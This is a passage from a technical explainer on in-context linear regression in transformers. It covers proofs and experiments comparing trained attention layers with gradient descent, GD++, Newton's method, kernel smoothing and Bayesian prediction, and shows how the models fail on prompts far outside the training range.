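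One step is also not very accurate. With the sum divided by N, the best step size for noiseless outputs is N/(N + d + 1), which gives a normalised error of (d + 1)/(N + d + 1). With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, that error is 0.34, more than 500 times that of the transformer Garg and colleagues trained, so the transformer's 12 layers must be doing much more than a single gradient step.

Even if a layer that carries out gradient descent has the lowest loss, training could get stuck at other weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that this doesn't happen in an idealised case. They analysed training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exact average loss over infinitely many prompts. The outputs had no noise, and the inputs came from a Gaussian distribution with any covariance matrix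 Λ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction and how they correlate.

The starting weights also had to be small and have a special form. For instance, only the entry of V that passes on the outputs could be nonzero. Zhang and colleagues left other starting weights to future work. The result doesn't cover training on a finite task pool, since every prompt had a new function.

After training on prompts with N examples, the layer's prediction for a test prompt with M examples is

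x_query · Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I.

Here tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances. This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent with A = Γ⁻¹. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary gradient descent step wouldn't work when the inputs are correlated or vary more in some directions than in others. With many examples, a step of size 1 predicts x_query·Λw, which differs from the right answer x_query·w unless Λ is the identity matrix.

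The prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/M + 1/N², where M is the length of the test prompt and N is the length of the training prompts, so longer test prompts help only up to a point. In 20 dimensions with Λ = I and N = 40, the layer's predictions approach 66% of the correct value as the test prompt grows, which leaves a normalised error of 0.12. The layer learned to scale its predictions down because a sum over 40 examples is unreliable, and it still does so when the test prompt has a million examples.

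Γ also depends on the inputs seen in training. If every input in a test prompt doubles, including the query, the example outputs double too. The prediction becomes eight times as large, although the correct answer only doubles.

### What preconditioning does, and deeper linear models

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found the same best weights for one layer and explained why the preconditioner isn't simply Λ⁻¹. In a direction where the inputs have variance λᵢ, it multiplies the gradient by

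1 / ( (1 + 1/N) λᵢ + (sum of all variances)/N ).

Suppose the inputs have five uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and a prompt has 20 examples. The inverse of the covariance matrix would strengthen the weakest direction 16 times as much as the strongest ones. The formula gives multipliers of about 4.3 for the weakest direction and 0.82 for the strongest, a ratio of 5.3. The second term limits this correction because, with few examples, strengthening a weak direction also magnifies its accidental correlations with the strong ones. As N grows, this term approaches zero and the preconditioner approaches Λ⁻¹.

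The distribution of the weight vectors in the training tasks also affects which preconditioner, and therefore which version of gradient descent, is best. Ahn and colleagues drew the weight vectors from N(0, I) for this result. Mahankali and colleagues drew them from N(0, Λ⁻¹), which makes every direction equally important for the outputs, and the best preconditioner was exactly Λ⁻¹ apart from the step size.

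Ahn and colleagues also showed that if the weight matrices of a linear attention model have the same zeros as in the one-step construction, L layers perform exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, each with its own matrix A. For two layers and inputs from N(0, I), they proved that if the A matrices are also required to be symmetric, some of the best weights have diagonal A matrices, which give each coordinate its own step size.

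The results for more than one layer are weaker. For weight vectors drawn from N(0, Λ⁻¹), Ahn and colleagues proved that models in which every layer's A is a multiple of Λ⁻¹ include some where the gradient of the training loss is arbitrarily close to zero. Training could settle at such weights, but they might not give the lowest loss, and they also proved that the loss can have several such points. When they let the layers transform the inputs as well as the outputs, a similar result led to an accelerated method that von Oswald and colleagues had already seen in trained models and called GD++.

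The multi-layer proofs don't show that training reaches any of these weights. In experiments, however, Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer models whose matrices approached the predicted form and whose loss came close to zero.

### What softmax changes

The simple construction does not work with softmax. In the example with two inputs, softmax turns the scores 0 and 1 into shares of 0.27 and 0.73, and the prediction is 0.27·2 + 0.73·1 = 1.27. Because the layer averages the outputs 2 and 1, its prediction always lies between them and cannot reach −1.

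A layer can get around this with two heads whose scores are small and have opposite signs. Subtracting one head's result from the other's cancels the equal part of the shares and leaves a gradient step that uses each score minus the average score. In the example, the scores 0 and 1 become −0.5 and 0.5, and the prediction is ½(2·(−0.5) + 1·0.5) = −0.25. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that trained softmax layers with two or more heads approximate this "debiased" gradient step and outperform single-head layers.

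Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, gave the first proof that training a softmax layer succeeds on such tasks, but the layer learned something closer to looking up the answer. Each input was one of K fixed, mutually perpendicular unit vectors. They trained only the scores, starting from zero, and kept the value matrix fixed. They assumed prompts long enough to contain every vector many times.

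After training, the layer put nearly all its attention on the examples with the same input as the query and returned their average output. This works for a new w, so the layer hasn't memorised functions. But the prompt already contains the answer, so the layer never has to combine information from different inputs. When one input vector was much more common than the others, the layer learned to answer queries about it before queries about the rare ones.

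With Gaussian inputs and long prompts, softmax matters much less. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) uses a property of the Gaussian distribution. If inputs come from N(0, 1) and each gets a weight of e^(ax), the weighted inputs are again Gaussian but centred at a instead of 0, so their weighted average is a. In attention, a is proportional to the query, so with unlimited examples the layer's result is a linear function of the query, as with linear attention. The outputs in a long prompt also spread widely on both sides of zero, so an average of them is no longer confined to a narrow range.

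Boursier and Boyer proved that the layer stays close to this limit throughout training if the prompts are long enough. This let them apply the convergence result by Zhang and colleagues to a single softmax layer, including for correlated inputs. The constants in their bounds depend on the dimension and on the layer's weights, so we can't tell from the bounds whether 40 examples are enough or 40,000 are needed. Boursier and Boyer also criticise the earlier proof by Huang and colleagues for its restrictive assumptions about the data, and the training analysis in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* for relying on a non-standard optimisation algorithm.

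*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the theory to classification. It proves that a softmax layer can learn one step of normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that step size doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. Applying the trained layer repeatedly gives further steps. But the layer was trained to match the result of one ordinary gradient step, not the correct label. The proof therefore shows that a layer can learn this kind of algorithm by imitation, but not that training on the classification task alone would produce it.

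Nearly all these proofs about training concern a single layer. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, proved that training can find the best weights for a softmax model of any depth with all its layers trained together, and they know of no earlier result of this kind. Their proof requires a specially designed optimiser and further conditions on the function to be learned. The data also came from one fixed linear map, so the model could store the function in its weights instead of inferring it from the prompt. These theorems leave open whether ordinary training would lead a deep softmax transformer to carry out gradient descent when each prompt uses a new linear function.

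## Testing whether a trained model uses gradient descent

The theorems show that a transformer can carry out gradient descent and that, for one layer of linear attention, training can produce weights that implement it. To find out whether a particular trained model works this way, researchers can compare it with the algorithm in six ways, listed here roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

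| Comparison | What the researcher measures | What a match leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | The average squared error at each number of context examples | Whether the two methods give the same answers |
| Predictions | The difference between the two answers to the same prompt | Whether the methods also agree on other kinds of prompt |
| Implied weights | The weight vector that best reproduces the model's predictions for one context | The same, although this catches some differences that typical queries hide |
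| Behaviour on shifted prompts | Predictions on prompts unlike those in training | Whether another method succeeds and fails on the same prompts |
| Internal quantities | Whether the hidden vectors contain quantities that the algorithm computes | Whether the model uses them |
| Parameters | The trained matrices next to hand-built ones | Very little |

Equal error is weak evidence that two methods give the same answers. If the right answer is 6, a method that predicts 5 has the same squared error as one that predicts 7, but their answers differ by 2. Garg and colleagues found that their transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares, which doesn't by itself show that the two gave the same answers.

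Comparing two models by their predictions usually gives the same result as comparing them by their implied weights. For two linear predictors a·x and b·x and queries drawn from N(0, I), the average squared difference between the predictions is exactly |a − b|², the squared distance between the weight vectors. The two comparisons can differ when the inputs hardly vary in some direction, because the predictors can then have very different weights for that direction and still make almost the same predictions.

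The order in the table is only rough. A model can contain a quantity without using it, so finding the quantity in the model may be weaker evidence than a match on well-chosen shifted prompts. Changing the quantity inside the model and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly would be stronger evidence. Gibson and colleagues did this with their Markov chains.

### A single layer of linear attention

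Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear self-attention on tasks with 10 dimensions and 10 examples. They compared it with a layer whose weights they set by hand so that it performs exactly one step of gradient descent from w = 0. The hand-built layer has one free number, the step size η, and they picked the value with the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks. They then measured three things on 10,000 validation tasks:

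- the distance between the two layers' predictions for the query
- the distance between the weight vectors the layers imply, which are the gradients of the predictions with respect to the query
- the cosine similarity of these weight vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths

By the end of training, both distances were close to zero and the cosine similarity was close to 1 over a wide range of settings. Two different algorithms could still produce such a match on ordinary prompts, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights, the behaviour on shifted prompts and the effect of applying the layer repeatedly.

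Different weights can produce the same layer, so von Oswald and colleagues first rescaled the trained matrix products for the scores and the values until the diagonal of the score product averaged 1. The rescaled matrices looked just like the hand-built ones. They then averaged the trained and hand-built matrices entry by entry, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the two original layers.

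This would be unlikely if the two layers worked differently. For example, 1 × 6 and 6 × 1 both equal 6, but averaging the two pairs gives 3.5 and 3.5, whose product is 12.25.

The shifted prompts used inputs from a wider range than the −1 to 1 used in training, weight vectors multiplied by a constant, or inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The trained layer's loss matched that of gradient descent each time. On larger inputs both became much worse, because a step size that suits small inputs is too large for big ones. This shared failure is better evidence of gradient descent than a shared success would be, because least squares would have succeeded on the larger inputs too. The test with larger weight vectors adds little, because multiplying the outputs by a constant multiplies the predictions of a layer of this form by the same constant, whatever its step size.

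If the layer performs a step of gradient descent, applying it again should perform another. At first the loss quickly diverged for both layers, because the best step size for a single step is too large for repeated steps. After von Oswald and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.75, the two losses fell together over 50 applications.

The evidence that this linear attention layer uses gradient descent is close to conclusive. But the layer can compute little else that is useful here, so the experiment mainly confirms that ordinary training reaches the weights the theorems describe.

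A similar comparison used sine waves, with 10 examples per prompt and a random amplitude and phase for each task. One model had a feed-forward network followed by a linear attention layer and learned all its weights. The other had its attention weights fixed to the gradient descent construction, and only its feed-forward network was trained. Both started from the same random feed-forward weights, and after training they made very similar predictions both before and after the attention step. The freely trained attention layer had therefore learned something close to a gradient step.

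### Deeper models and GD++

Plain gradient descent describes multi-layer models less well. Trained linear attention models with K layers generally predicted better than K steps of gradient descent, even with a tuned step size. They resembled gradient descent early in training but became less similar to it later.

Von Oswald and colleagues found a variant that fits better and called it GD++. Each step updates the outputs as before and also transforms every input, including the query:

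x ← (I − γXᵀX) x.

The rows of X are the current example inputs, and γ is a second number to tune.

The transformation makes the problem easier for the next gradient step. For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), XᵀX has the eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38, a ratio of 6.9, and the best fixed step size can leave 75% of the error. The transformation turns an eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.2, the eigenvalues become 0.59 and 0.33, a ratio of 1.8, and the best step size leaves at most 29% of the error. The correct answer stays the same because the query changes along with the examples, and a function that is linear in the old inputs is also linear in the new ones, with different weights.

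A large γ is harmful because a direction with λ = 1/γ would disappear. For prompts with 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues read a γ of about 0.099 from the weights of a trained model. They calculated that the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows very rapidly soon after γ exceeds 0.1, so the trained value was close to the useful limit.

The evidence for GD++ gets weaker as the models get deeper:

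- **Two layers with shared weights.** The model's predictions matched GD++ on ordinary and shifted prompts, and averaging its weights with those of the construction left the loss unchanged.
- **Five layers with separate weights.** The predictions matched almost perfectly once every layer had its own η and γ, ten numbers in all. Averaging the weights worked only for some random seeds.
- **Twelve layers with feed-forward networks and four heads each.** The predictions were still very similar to GD++, but on shifted prompts the match was worse than for shallow models.

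In models with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues also clipped all values to between −10 and 10, in both the trained model and its gradient descent counterpart. This limits how much the two losses can differ on extreme prompts, so the shifted-prompt test is less demanding for these models.

GD++ was introduced after plain gradient descent fell short, and it has more parameters to tune, so its match is less surprising than the match for the single layer. It also stretches the meaning of gradient descent, because it uses XᵀX, which describes the curvature of the squared error (how quickly its slope changes), while plain gradient descent uses only the slope.

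### Softmax heads and kernel smoothing

A single softmax head couldn't match one step of gradient descent in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, and tuning the learning rate and starting weights made no significant difference. With two heads, the loss was much lower and the predictions were much closer to those of gradient descent, although a gap remained. The two trained heads' score matrices had off-diagonal entries that were nearly equal and opposite, so adding the matrices cancelled these entries and left almost the diagonal matrix of the construction.

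*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* gives the most detailed account of what such heads learn. The models had one softmax layer and trained on prompts with 5 dimensions, 40 examples and a little noise. Whatever the number of heads, each head's trained matrices came down to two numbers, ω and μ, and its contribution to the prediction was

μ · Σ yᵢ exp(ω xᵢ·x_query) / Σ exp(ω xᵢ·x_query).

This is kernel smoothing, a classical method that predicts a weighted average of the example outputs, with more weight on examples whose inputs are similar to the query. Here the average is also multiplied by μ. A one-head model learned ω ≈ 0.52 and μ ≈ 1.42.

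A model with two heads learned ω ≈ 0.13 and μ ≈ 3.5 for one head and the negatives of those values for the other. Together, the two heads approximate a debiased gradient step with a step size of 2 × 0.13 × 3.5 ≈ 0.91. The best step size for a single step on noiseless prompts of this size is 40/46, or about 0.87.

With four heads, one had positive values, two shared the negative role, and one had weights close to zero. The predictions were practically the same as with two heads. Someone examining each head separately would have found several kernel smoothers but no gradient descent.

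For one layer, kernel smoothing and gradient descent can be two descriptions of the same formula. A gradient step from zero predicts a sum of the example outputs, each multiplied by its input's similarity to the query, xᵢ·x_query. This is kernel smoothing without dividing by the sum of the similarities. Von Oswald and colleagues point this out but consider the kernel description limited because it covers only a single layer. Further gradient steps correct the errors that remain on the examples, while a single smoothing step doesn't measure those errors.

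### Full transformers and least squares

Akyürek and colleagues tested ordinary transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward networks. They had no single construction whose weights they could compare with the trained ones, so they mainly compared behaviour. They measured the difference between two methods, A and B, in two ways, and divided each measure by the dimension d.

The squared prediction difference is the average of (A(x) − B(x))² over random contexts and queries x. For the implicit linear weight difference, they gave the model one context with many different queries and fitted a weight vector to its answers:

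ŵ_A = the w that minimises Σ (A(xᵢ) − w·xᵢ)².

They did the same for B and averaged |ŵ_A − ŵ_B|² over contexts. For methods that already produce a weight vector, such as ridge regression, they used that vector directly.

At d = 8, with clean data, the 16-layer transformer differed from least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures for almost any number of examples. It was considerably further from one step of gradient descent, a single pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time, and averages over the nearest inputs. With fewer than 8 examples, many weight vectors fit exactly. Least squares gives the one with the smallest weights, and the transformer used nearly the same one.

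That result rules out a single gradient step as a description of the model, but it does not rule out many steps. Gradient descent from w = 0 also converges to the smallest weights that fit the examples, because each step adds only multiples of the example inputs. So even when the model's predictions closely match least squares, we learn very little about how it computes them.

Akyürek and colleagues also measured how close the model's answers are to a linear function of the query. The answers were not entirely linear when there were fewer examples than dimensions, and they became more linear as examples were added. A method that first computed a weight vector and then multiplied it by the query would give linear answers for any number of examples.

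Shallower models behaved differently. Akyürek and colleagues trained models of several depths on clean data and compared them on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions:

| Layers | Closest method |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the match was poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The middle group's ridge-like behaviour probably reflects limited computation, since an iterative method that stops early produces weights that are too small, much as a ridge penalty does. It isn't a sensible response to noise, because the data are clean and least squares is therefore optimal.

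The width of the hidden vectors also mattered. Models came close to ridge regression with a width of about 16 for 8-dimensional problems and about 32 for 16-dimensional ones. An 8 × 8 matrix has 64 entries, so a model of width 16 can't hold one at a single position. This is evidence against models using the published construction that updates a matrix inverse, at least when they are this small.

Akyürek and colleagues looked for the intermediate results of an algorithm by training probes, small networks that predict a chosen quantity from the frozen model's hidden vectors. In a model trained on 4-dimensional tasks, the probes recovered the vector Xᵀy from about layer 7 onwards and the least-squares weights w from about layer 12. Each probe learned which positions to read from. For short prompts, it relied mostly on the position of the latest output, where a method that updates its estimate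 with each example would store the result.

A powerful probe might calculate w itself instead of finding it in the model. Two checks make this less likely. The probes did badly on the input layer, although the inputs contain all the information needed to calculate w. Akyürek and colleagues also trained a control model on tasks whose weights were always 1, so it could make predictions without using its context, and then gave it prompts with random weights. Probes on the control model recovered the quantities much less accurately.

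The probes can't identify which algorithm the model uses. Gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use Xᵀy and then arrive at a weight vector, so finding Xᵀy before the weight vector is consistent with all three. The probes also had to be nonlinear to work well, whereas the published constructions store these quantities directly.

### Evidence for a faster method

If each layer performed one step of gradient descent, the predictions should improve from layer to layer at the speed of gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, measured this speed and found that it was much higher. They compared it with an iterative version of Newton's method, which estimates the inverse of S = XᵀX. Starting from a rough estimate M₀, it repeats

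M ← 2M − MSM

and predicts with the weights w = MXᵀy.

The toy prompt 1 → 2, 2 → 4 has S = 5 and Xᵀy = 10, so the correct M is 0.2. Starting from M₀ = 0.1, Newton's method gives the weights below. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives the same first two values and then converges more slowly.

| Estimate | Newton's method | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.5 |
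| Third | 1.875 | 1.75 |
| Fourth | 1.992 | 1.875 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the answer, so an error of 0.5 falls to 0.25, then 0.0625, then 0.004. Newton's method and others that use curvature are called second-order methods.

Fu and colleagues used the same 12-layer model and 20-dimensional task as Garg and colleagues. They froze the trained model and fitted a new linear readout to each layer, so that every layer made its own prediction. They then found how many steps of Newton's method, and how many of gradient descent, gave errors most similar to each layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton steps. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same layers, and some single layers advanced by the equivalent of hundreds of gradient steps. The predictions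 from the last few layers nearly matched those of least squares.

The final similarity scores alone would have been poor evidence, because Newton's method and gradient descent both converge to the least-squares solution. The cosine similarity between the transformer's errors and those of Newton's method was 0.991, compared with 0.957 for gradient descent. The speed of convergence across layers separates the two methods much more clearly.

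The most telling experiment used inputs that vary ten times as much in half of the directions as in the other half, with new random directions for every prompt. On this data, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while Newton's method needed 21, about as many as on ordinary data. A 12-layer transformer trained on these prompts performed about as well as the 21 Newton steps. It couldn't have used one fixed preconditioner, because the right correction changes with every prompt and the model has to work it out from the examples.

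A transformer can take a Newton step without storing M. Fu and colleagues let the position of each input x hold both x and Mx. An attention layer then computes MSMx as a sum over the examples,

MSMx = Σ (Mxᵢ)(xᵢ·Mx),

in which xᵢ·Mx is the score and Mxᵢ the value. Subtracting this sum from 2Mx gives the new Mx. The construction needs k + 8 layers for k steps and a width proportional to d. It uses ReLU in place of softmax and lets every position receive information from all the others, so it isn't a description of the trained model, whose layers advanced by three steps each.

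Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates "some second-order method". BFGS, which also uses curvature, matched the layers about as well. Their result is also more compatible with the earlier evidence for GD++ than it seems. Plain gradient descent after k steps involves powers of S up to about k, while Newton's method doubles the highest power at each step. GD++'s input transformation roughly triples it, because S becomes (I − γS)S(I − γS). By this rough count, a GD++ layer corresponds to about 1.6 Newton steps. Fu and colleagues also note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that can mimic Newton's method.

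The transformer may also use a direct formula. Least squares with one input and no constant term is a single division, which gives 10/5 = 2 for the toy prompt. Linear attention has no division, but most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries. Akyürek and colleagues showed that a model can use this to divide by a chosen number if it places a very large multiple of that number in the vector, which makes the spread proportional to it. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports a transformer with linear attention that uses this trick to approximate the direct solution.

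### The Bayesian account

In the Bayesian account, the model gives the same answer as an ideal Bayesian predictor. How it computes this answer stays open.

Akyürek and colleagues tested this by training models on data with several noise levels and spreads of the weights, then comparing each model with ridge regression at different penalties. The penalty that best matched the model was always the one that gives the Bayesian answer. Plain least squares has no penalty, so it can't explain this result. A gradient descent account would have to include the noise level in the step sizes or the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes the learned algorithm as shaped by the training distribution.

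In this experiment, gradient descent on a loss with the right penalty converges to the same answer as Bayesian averaging. The two methods give different answers when the weights don't come from a Gaussian. With the earlier pool, which contains only the weights +1 and −1, changing the single example from 1 → 0.5 to 1 → 1 raises the Bayesian estimate only from about 0.96 to 0.999, while the estimates from least squares, ridge regression and any fixed number of gradient steps from zero would double.

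Raventós and colleagues' finite task pools provide this kind of test, with mixed results. Models trained on small pools gave pool-based answers that fixed-step gradient descent on a linear model could not produce. Models trained on large pools made ridge-like predictions. These are still Bayesian if the prior is the full Gaussian distribution, but a Bayesian account then has to explain why the model adopts that prior instead of the one it was trained on.

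The predictions of Akyürek and colleagues' shallow models also differ from the Bayesian answer. A one-layer model's predictions are closest to those of a single gradient step because the model can't compute anything better. The Bayesian account therefore works best for large models, and explaining what small models do also requires an account of the algorithm they use.

### Prompts that separate the methods

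Two methods that give the same answers on the training distribution have the same loss and the same gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions, so training doesn't favour either one. Testing on more prompts from that distribution can't distinguish them either, so researchers need prompts on which the methods give different answers.

Even a prompt with only two examples can do this, such as (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 1 with the query (0, 1), for which the correct answer is −1. The table gives the predictions of three methods for this prompt and two altered versions.

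| Prompt | Correct answer | Least squares | One gradient step, η = 1 | Softmax smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.27 |
| All outputs doubled | −2 | −2 | 1 | 2.54 |
| All inputs doubled, same function | −2 | −2 | 4 | 2.04 |

Doubling the outputs doubles all three predictions, so it cannot separate these methods from each other. Doubling the inputs and the query does.

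Adding noise separates least squares from ridge regression, and using inputs that vary more in some random directions than in others separates gradient descent from Newton's method. The order of the examples affects only methods that process them one at a time. Fu and colleagues used this to compare transformers with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step. The LSTM fitted recent examples better than early ones, and its errors had a similarity of 0.954 to those of gradient descent run one example at a time, compared with 0.806 for the transformer.

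Scaling the outputs is a good test of whether a transformer uses any of the classical methods, though it can't distinguish between them. Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero, Newton's method and kernel smoothing all multiply their predictions by the same factor as the outputs. If a transformer uses one of them, making the outputs ten times as large should increase its squared error a hundredfold.

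*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* reports such a test. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1 and tested it on lines with larger coefficients.

| Method | Squared error with coefficients up to 1 | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27 |
| Kernel smoothing | 0.023 | 0.27 | 2.75 |
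| Kernel ridge regression, polynomial kernel | 0.000022 | 0.00021 | 0.0023 |

The two kernel methods got about a hundred times worse, as expected, while the transformer got about three million times worse. Always predicting zero would have given an error of about 44 in the last column, so the model was still using its context, though not very well.

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found the same on 5-dimensional tasks with 20 examples. When they drew the hidden weights from a distribution ten times as wide, a 12-layer transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, while gradient descent kept about the same order of precision. They also trained models with up to 64 layers. At first, extra layers helped more than extra gradient steps would, in line with Fu and colleagues' finding, but the improvement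 stopped at a squared error of about 10⁻⁸, with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

These results show that the whole model isn't an exact copy of any of the classical algorithms, but it could still approximate one within the training range. Reducing an error of 10⁻⁸ further barely lowers the training loss, and Fu and colleagues suspect that this is why the last layers in their models slow down. Some of the failure on large outputs also comes from the architecture. A standard transformer normalises its hidden vector just before the final readout, so its predictions have a fixed maximum size whatever the earlier layers compute. This limit isn't the only cause, because a model trained without the final normalisation also failed on larger coefficients.

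*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar failures on shifted prompts as consistent with memorisation rather than a learned algorithm. If memorisation means recalling training functions, that conclusion goes too far. Within the training range, these models predict new functions far more accurately than they could by recalling the closest training function. A procedure can work on new functions and still fail when the inputs or outputs are much larger or smaller than those seen in training.

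Liu and colleagues traced part of the imprecision to multiplication, which gradient descent needs at every step. They proved that a single-head softmax attention layer can't square numbers exactly, and an 8-layer transformer trained only to multiply still had a squared error of about 10⁻⁶. They then trained models built from multiplications and additions, including one with linear attention, to reproduce single steps of gradient descent. When applied repeatedly, these models reached an error of about 10⁻¹³. Because they were trained on gradient descent itself, the result shows that a network can learn the algorithm precisely, but not that it would learn it when trained only to predict the answer.

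## Finding what the model still carries over from training

When every training prompt has a new function, a model gains little from storing individual functions, but its weights still hold knowledge of the task family. This knowledge improves predictions on prompts like those in training but can make predictions much worse on other prompts, so researchers can use those other prompts to find out what the model has learned about the family.

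### Where the knowledge helps

Garg and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each of their three richer function classes and compared it with methods suited to that class.

The sparse linear functions have only 3 nonzero weights out of 20, so someone who knows this can estimate them from far fewer than 20 examples. A standard method is Lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to exactly zero. With 10 examples, Lasso had a normalised error of 0.08 and the transformer 0.09, while least squares averages 0.50. With 5 examples, the transformer was slightly ahead, with an error of 0.58 against Lasso's 0.62. Lasso also needs many iterations, whereas the transformer predicts in a single pass.

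With 100 examples, the transformer's error on decision trees was 0.12, compared with 0.80 for greedy tree learning, which picks one check at a time, and 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small trees. But the transformer had trained on trees that only check whether numbers are positive, while the other methods had to find the thresholds themselves. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, its error fell to 0.31, closing more than half of its gap with the transformer. The transformer could also learn from training that every tree makes exactly four checks. Its lead therefore doesn't show that it would be better on decision trees in general.

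The third class consists of random two-layer networks. The comparison method trained a new network of the same shape on each prompt's context examples, using Adam for 5,000 steps. With 100 examples, this method and the transformer both had an error of 0.17.

Garg and colleagues then tested the transformer trained on networks on linear functions. Its error was 0.34 with 20 examples and 0.01 with 100, while the transformer trained on linear functions had an error of 0.02 with 20 examples. Both models have the same architecture, so the difference comes from what each learned about the function family it was trained on. Twenty noiseless examples fully determine a linear function only if the model treats the function as linear.

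### Changing one property at a time

Researchers test which assumptions about the task family a model has learned by keeping the trained model fixed, changing one property of the prompts and measuring the error again. They also need a comparison method, because some changes make the problem harder for any method.

Garg and colleagues did this with their main model, trained on clean linear functions in 20 dimensions. They kept the average squared length of the inputs the same in every test except those on scale. Otherwise, a test of skewed inputs, for example, might also have tested larger inputs.

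| Change to the prompts | Normalised error with 40 examples |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.0006 |
| Weights multiplied by 1/3 | 0.0012 |
| Weights multiplied by 3 | 0.028 |
| All inputs multiplied by 1/3 | 0.30 |
| All inputs multiplied by 2 | 0.043 |
| All inputs multiplied by 3 | 0.58 |
| Examples and query in different orthants | 0.004 |
| All inputs in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| Query identical to one of the examples | 0.0005 |

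The model's error grew much less with larger weights than with larger inputs. Garg and colleagues don't state whether they divided the errors on scaled prompts by the square of the scale. If they didn't, the errors at a factor of 3 look nine times too large compared with the others. Even after correcting for that, the error relative to the size of the outputs rose about fivefold for larger weights and a hundredfold for larger inputs.

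The test with different orthants rules out nearest-neighbour lookup. An orthant is a region in which each coordinate keeps the same sign, and a 20-dimensional space has about a million of them. The program drew all the example inputs from one random orthant, so the query almost always fell into another. A method that averages the outputs of the closest examples does badly here, because even the closest examples lie in the wrong orthant. The transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares, so the model must have combined the examples into a rule that also holds in other orthants.

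The subspace test checks whether the model needs inputs that span 20 dimensions. When all inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, 10 examples are enough in principle. The model's error was 0.036 with 10 examples and 0.0014 with 20, compared with about 0.5 and 0.02 on ordinary prompts. It therefore used the redundancy among the inputs, even though ordinary prompts with up to 20 examples have none.

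In another test, the query was perpendicular to all the example inputs, so the examples contained no information about the answer. The best prediction is then 0, and the model's error was close to 1, as expected for that prediction.

Skewed inputs were harder for the model. Garg and colleagues made the variance in the i-th direction proportional to 1/i² and chose new random directions for every prompt. The first direction accounts for 63% of the total variance and the last for less than 0.2%. The model matched least squares up to 10 examples. After that its error stopped falling, though in most cases it was still less than half that of the nearest-neighbour method. During training, all directions had the same variance, so the model had little training on directions in which the inputs barely differ.

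The model's response to noise shows most clearly what it learned about the family. With noise of variance 1 in the outputs, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 would be the best method. The model instead followed least squares, including the peak in error at around 20 examples. At that point an exact fit is only just possible, so least squares has to fit all the noise, and inputs that nearly overlap magnify it. Its training data had no noise, and it treated the noisy outputs as exact. The models that Akyürek and colleagues trained on noisy data applied a suitable ridge penalty.

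### Boundary values

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) dispute the view that transformers learn a regression algorithm. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, they tested transformers much further outside the training range. They trained over 30 models, from one layer with one head to 18 layers with 8 heads, on straight lines y = ax + b. For the models in the table below, they drew a, b and x from N(0, 1) in training, then tested on lines whose coefficients had a larger standard deviation. The table gives squared errors, not divided by the size of the outputs.

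| Method | Standard deviation 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12-layer transformer | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Average of the three nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always predicting zero | 2.19 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199 |

Least squares made no error in any column. The transformer did better than the nearest-neighbour average on ordinary prompts, about as well at three times the training spread, and far worse at ten times.

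The errors have a regular pattern. Naim and colleagues found that every model had "boundary values", an upper and a lower limit that its predictions did not cross. They trained one model with a, b and x between −5 and 5, so the largest possible output in training was 5·5 + 5 = 30. On the line y = 9x, its predictions were accurate up to about 30 and then stayed there. Much further out, they became erratic. The limits were about ±13.7 for the 12-layer model trained on N(0, 1) and about ±12 for a 6-layer model.

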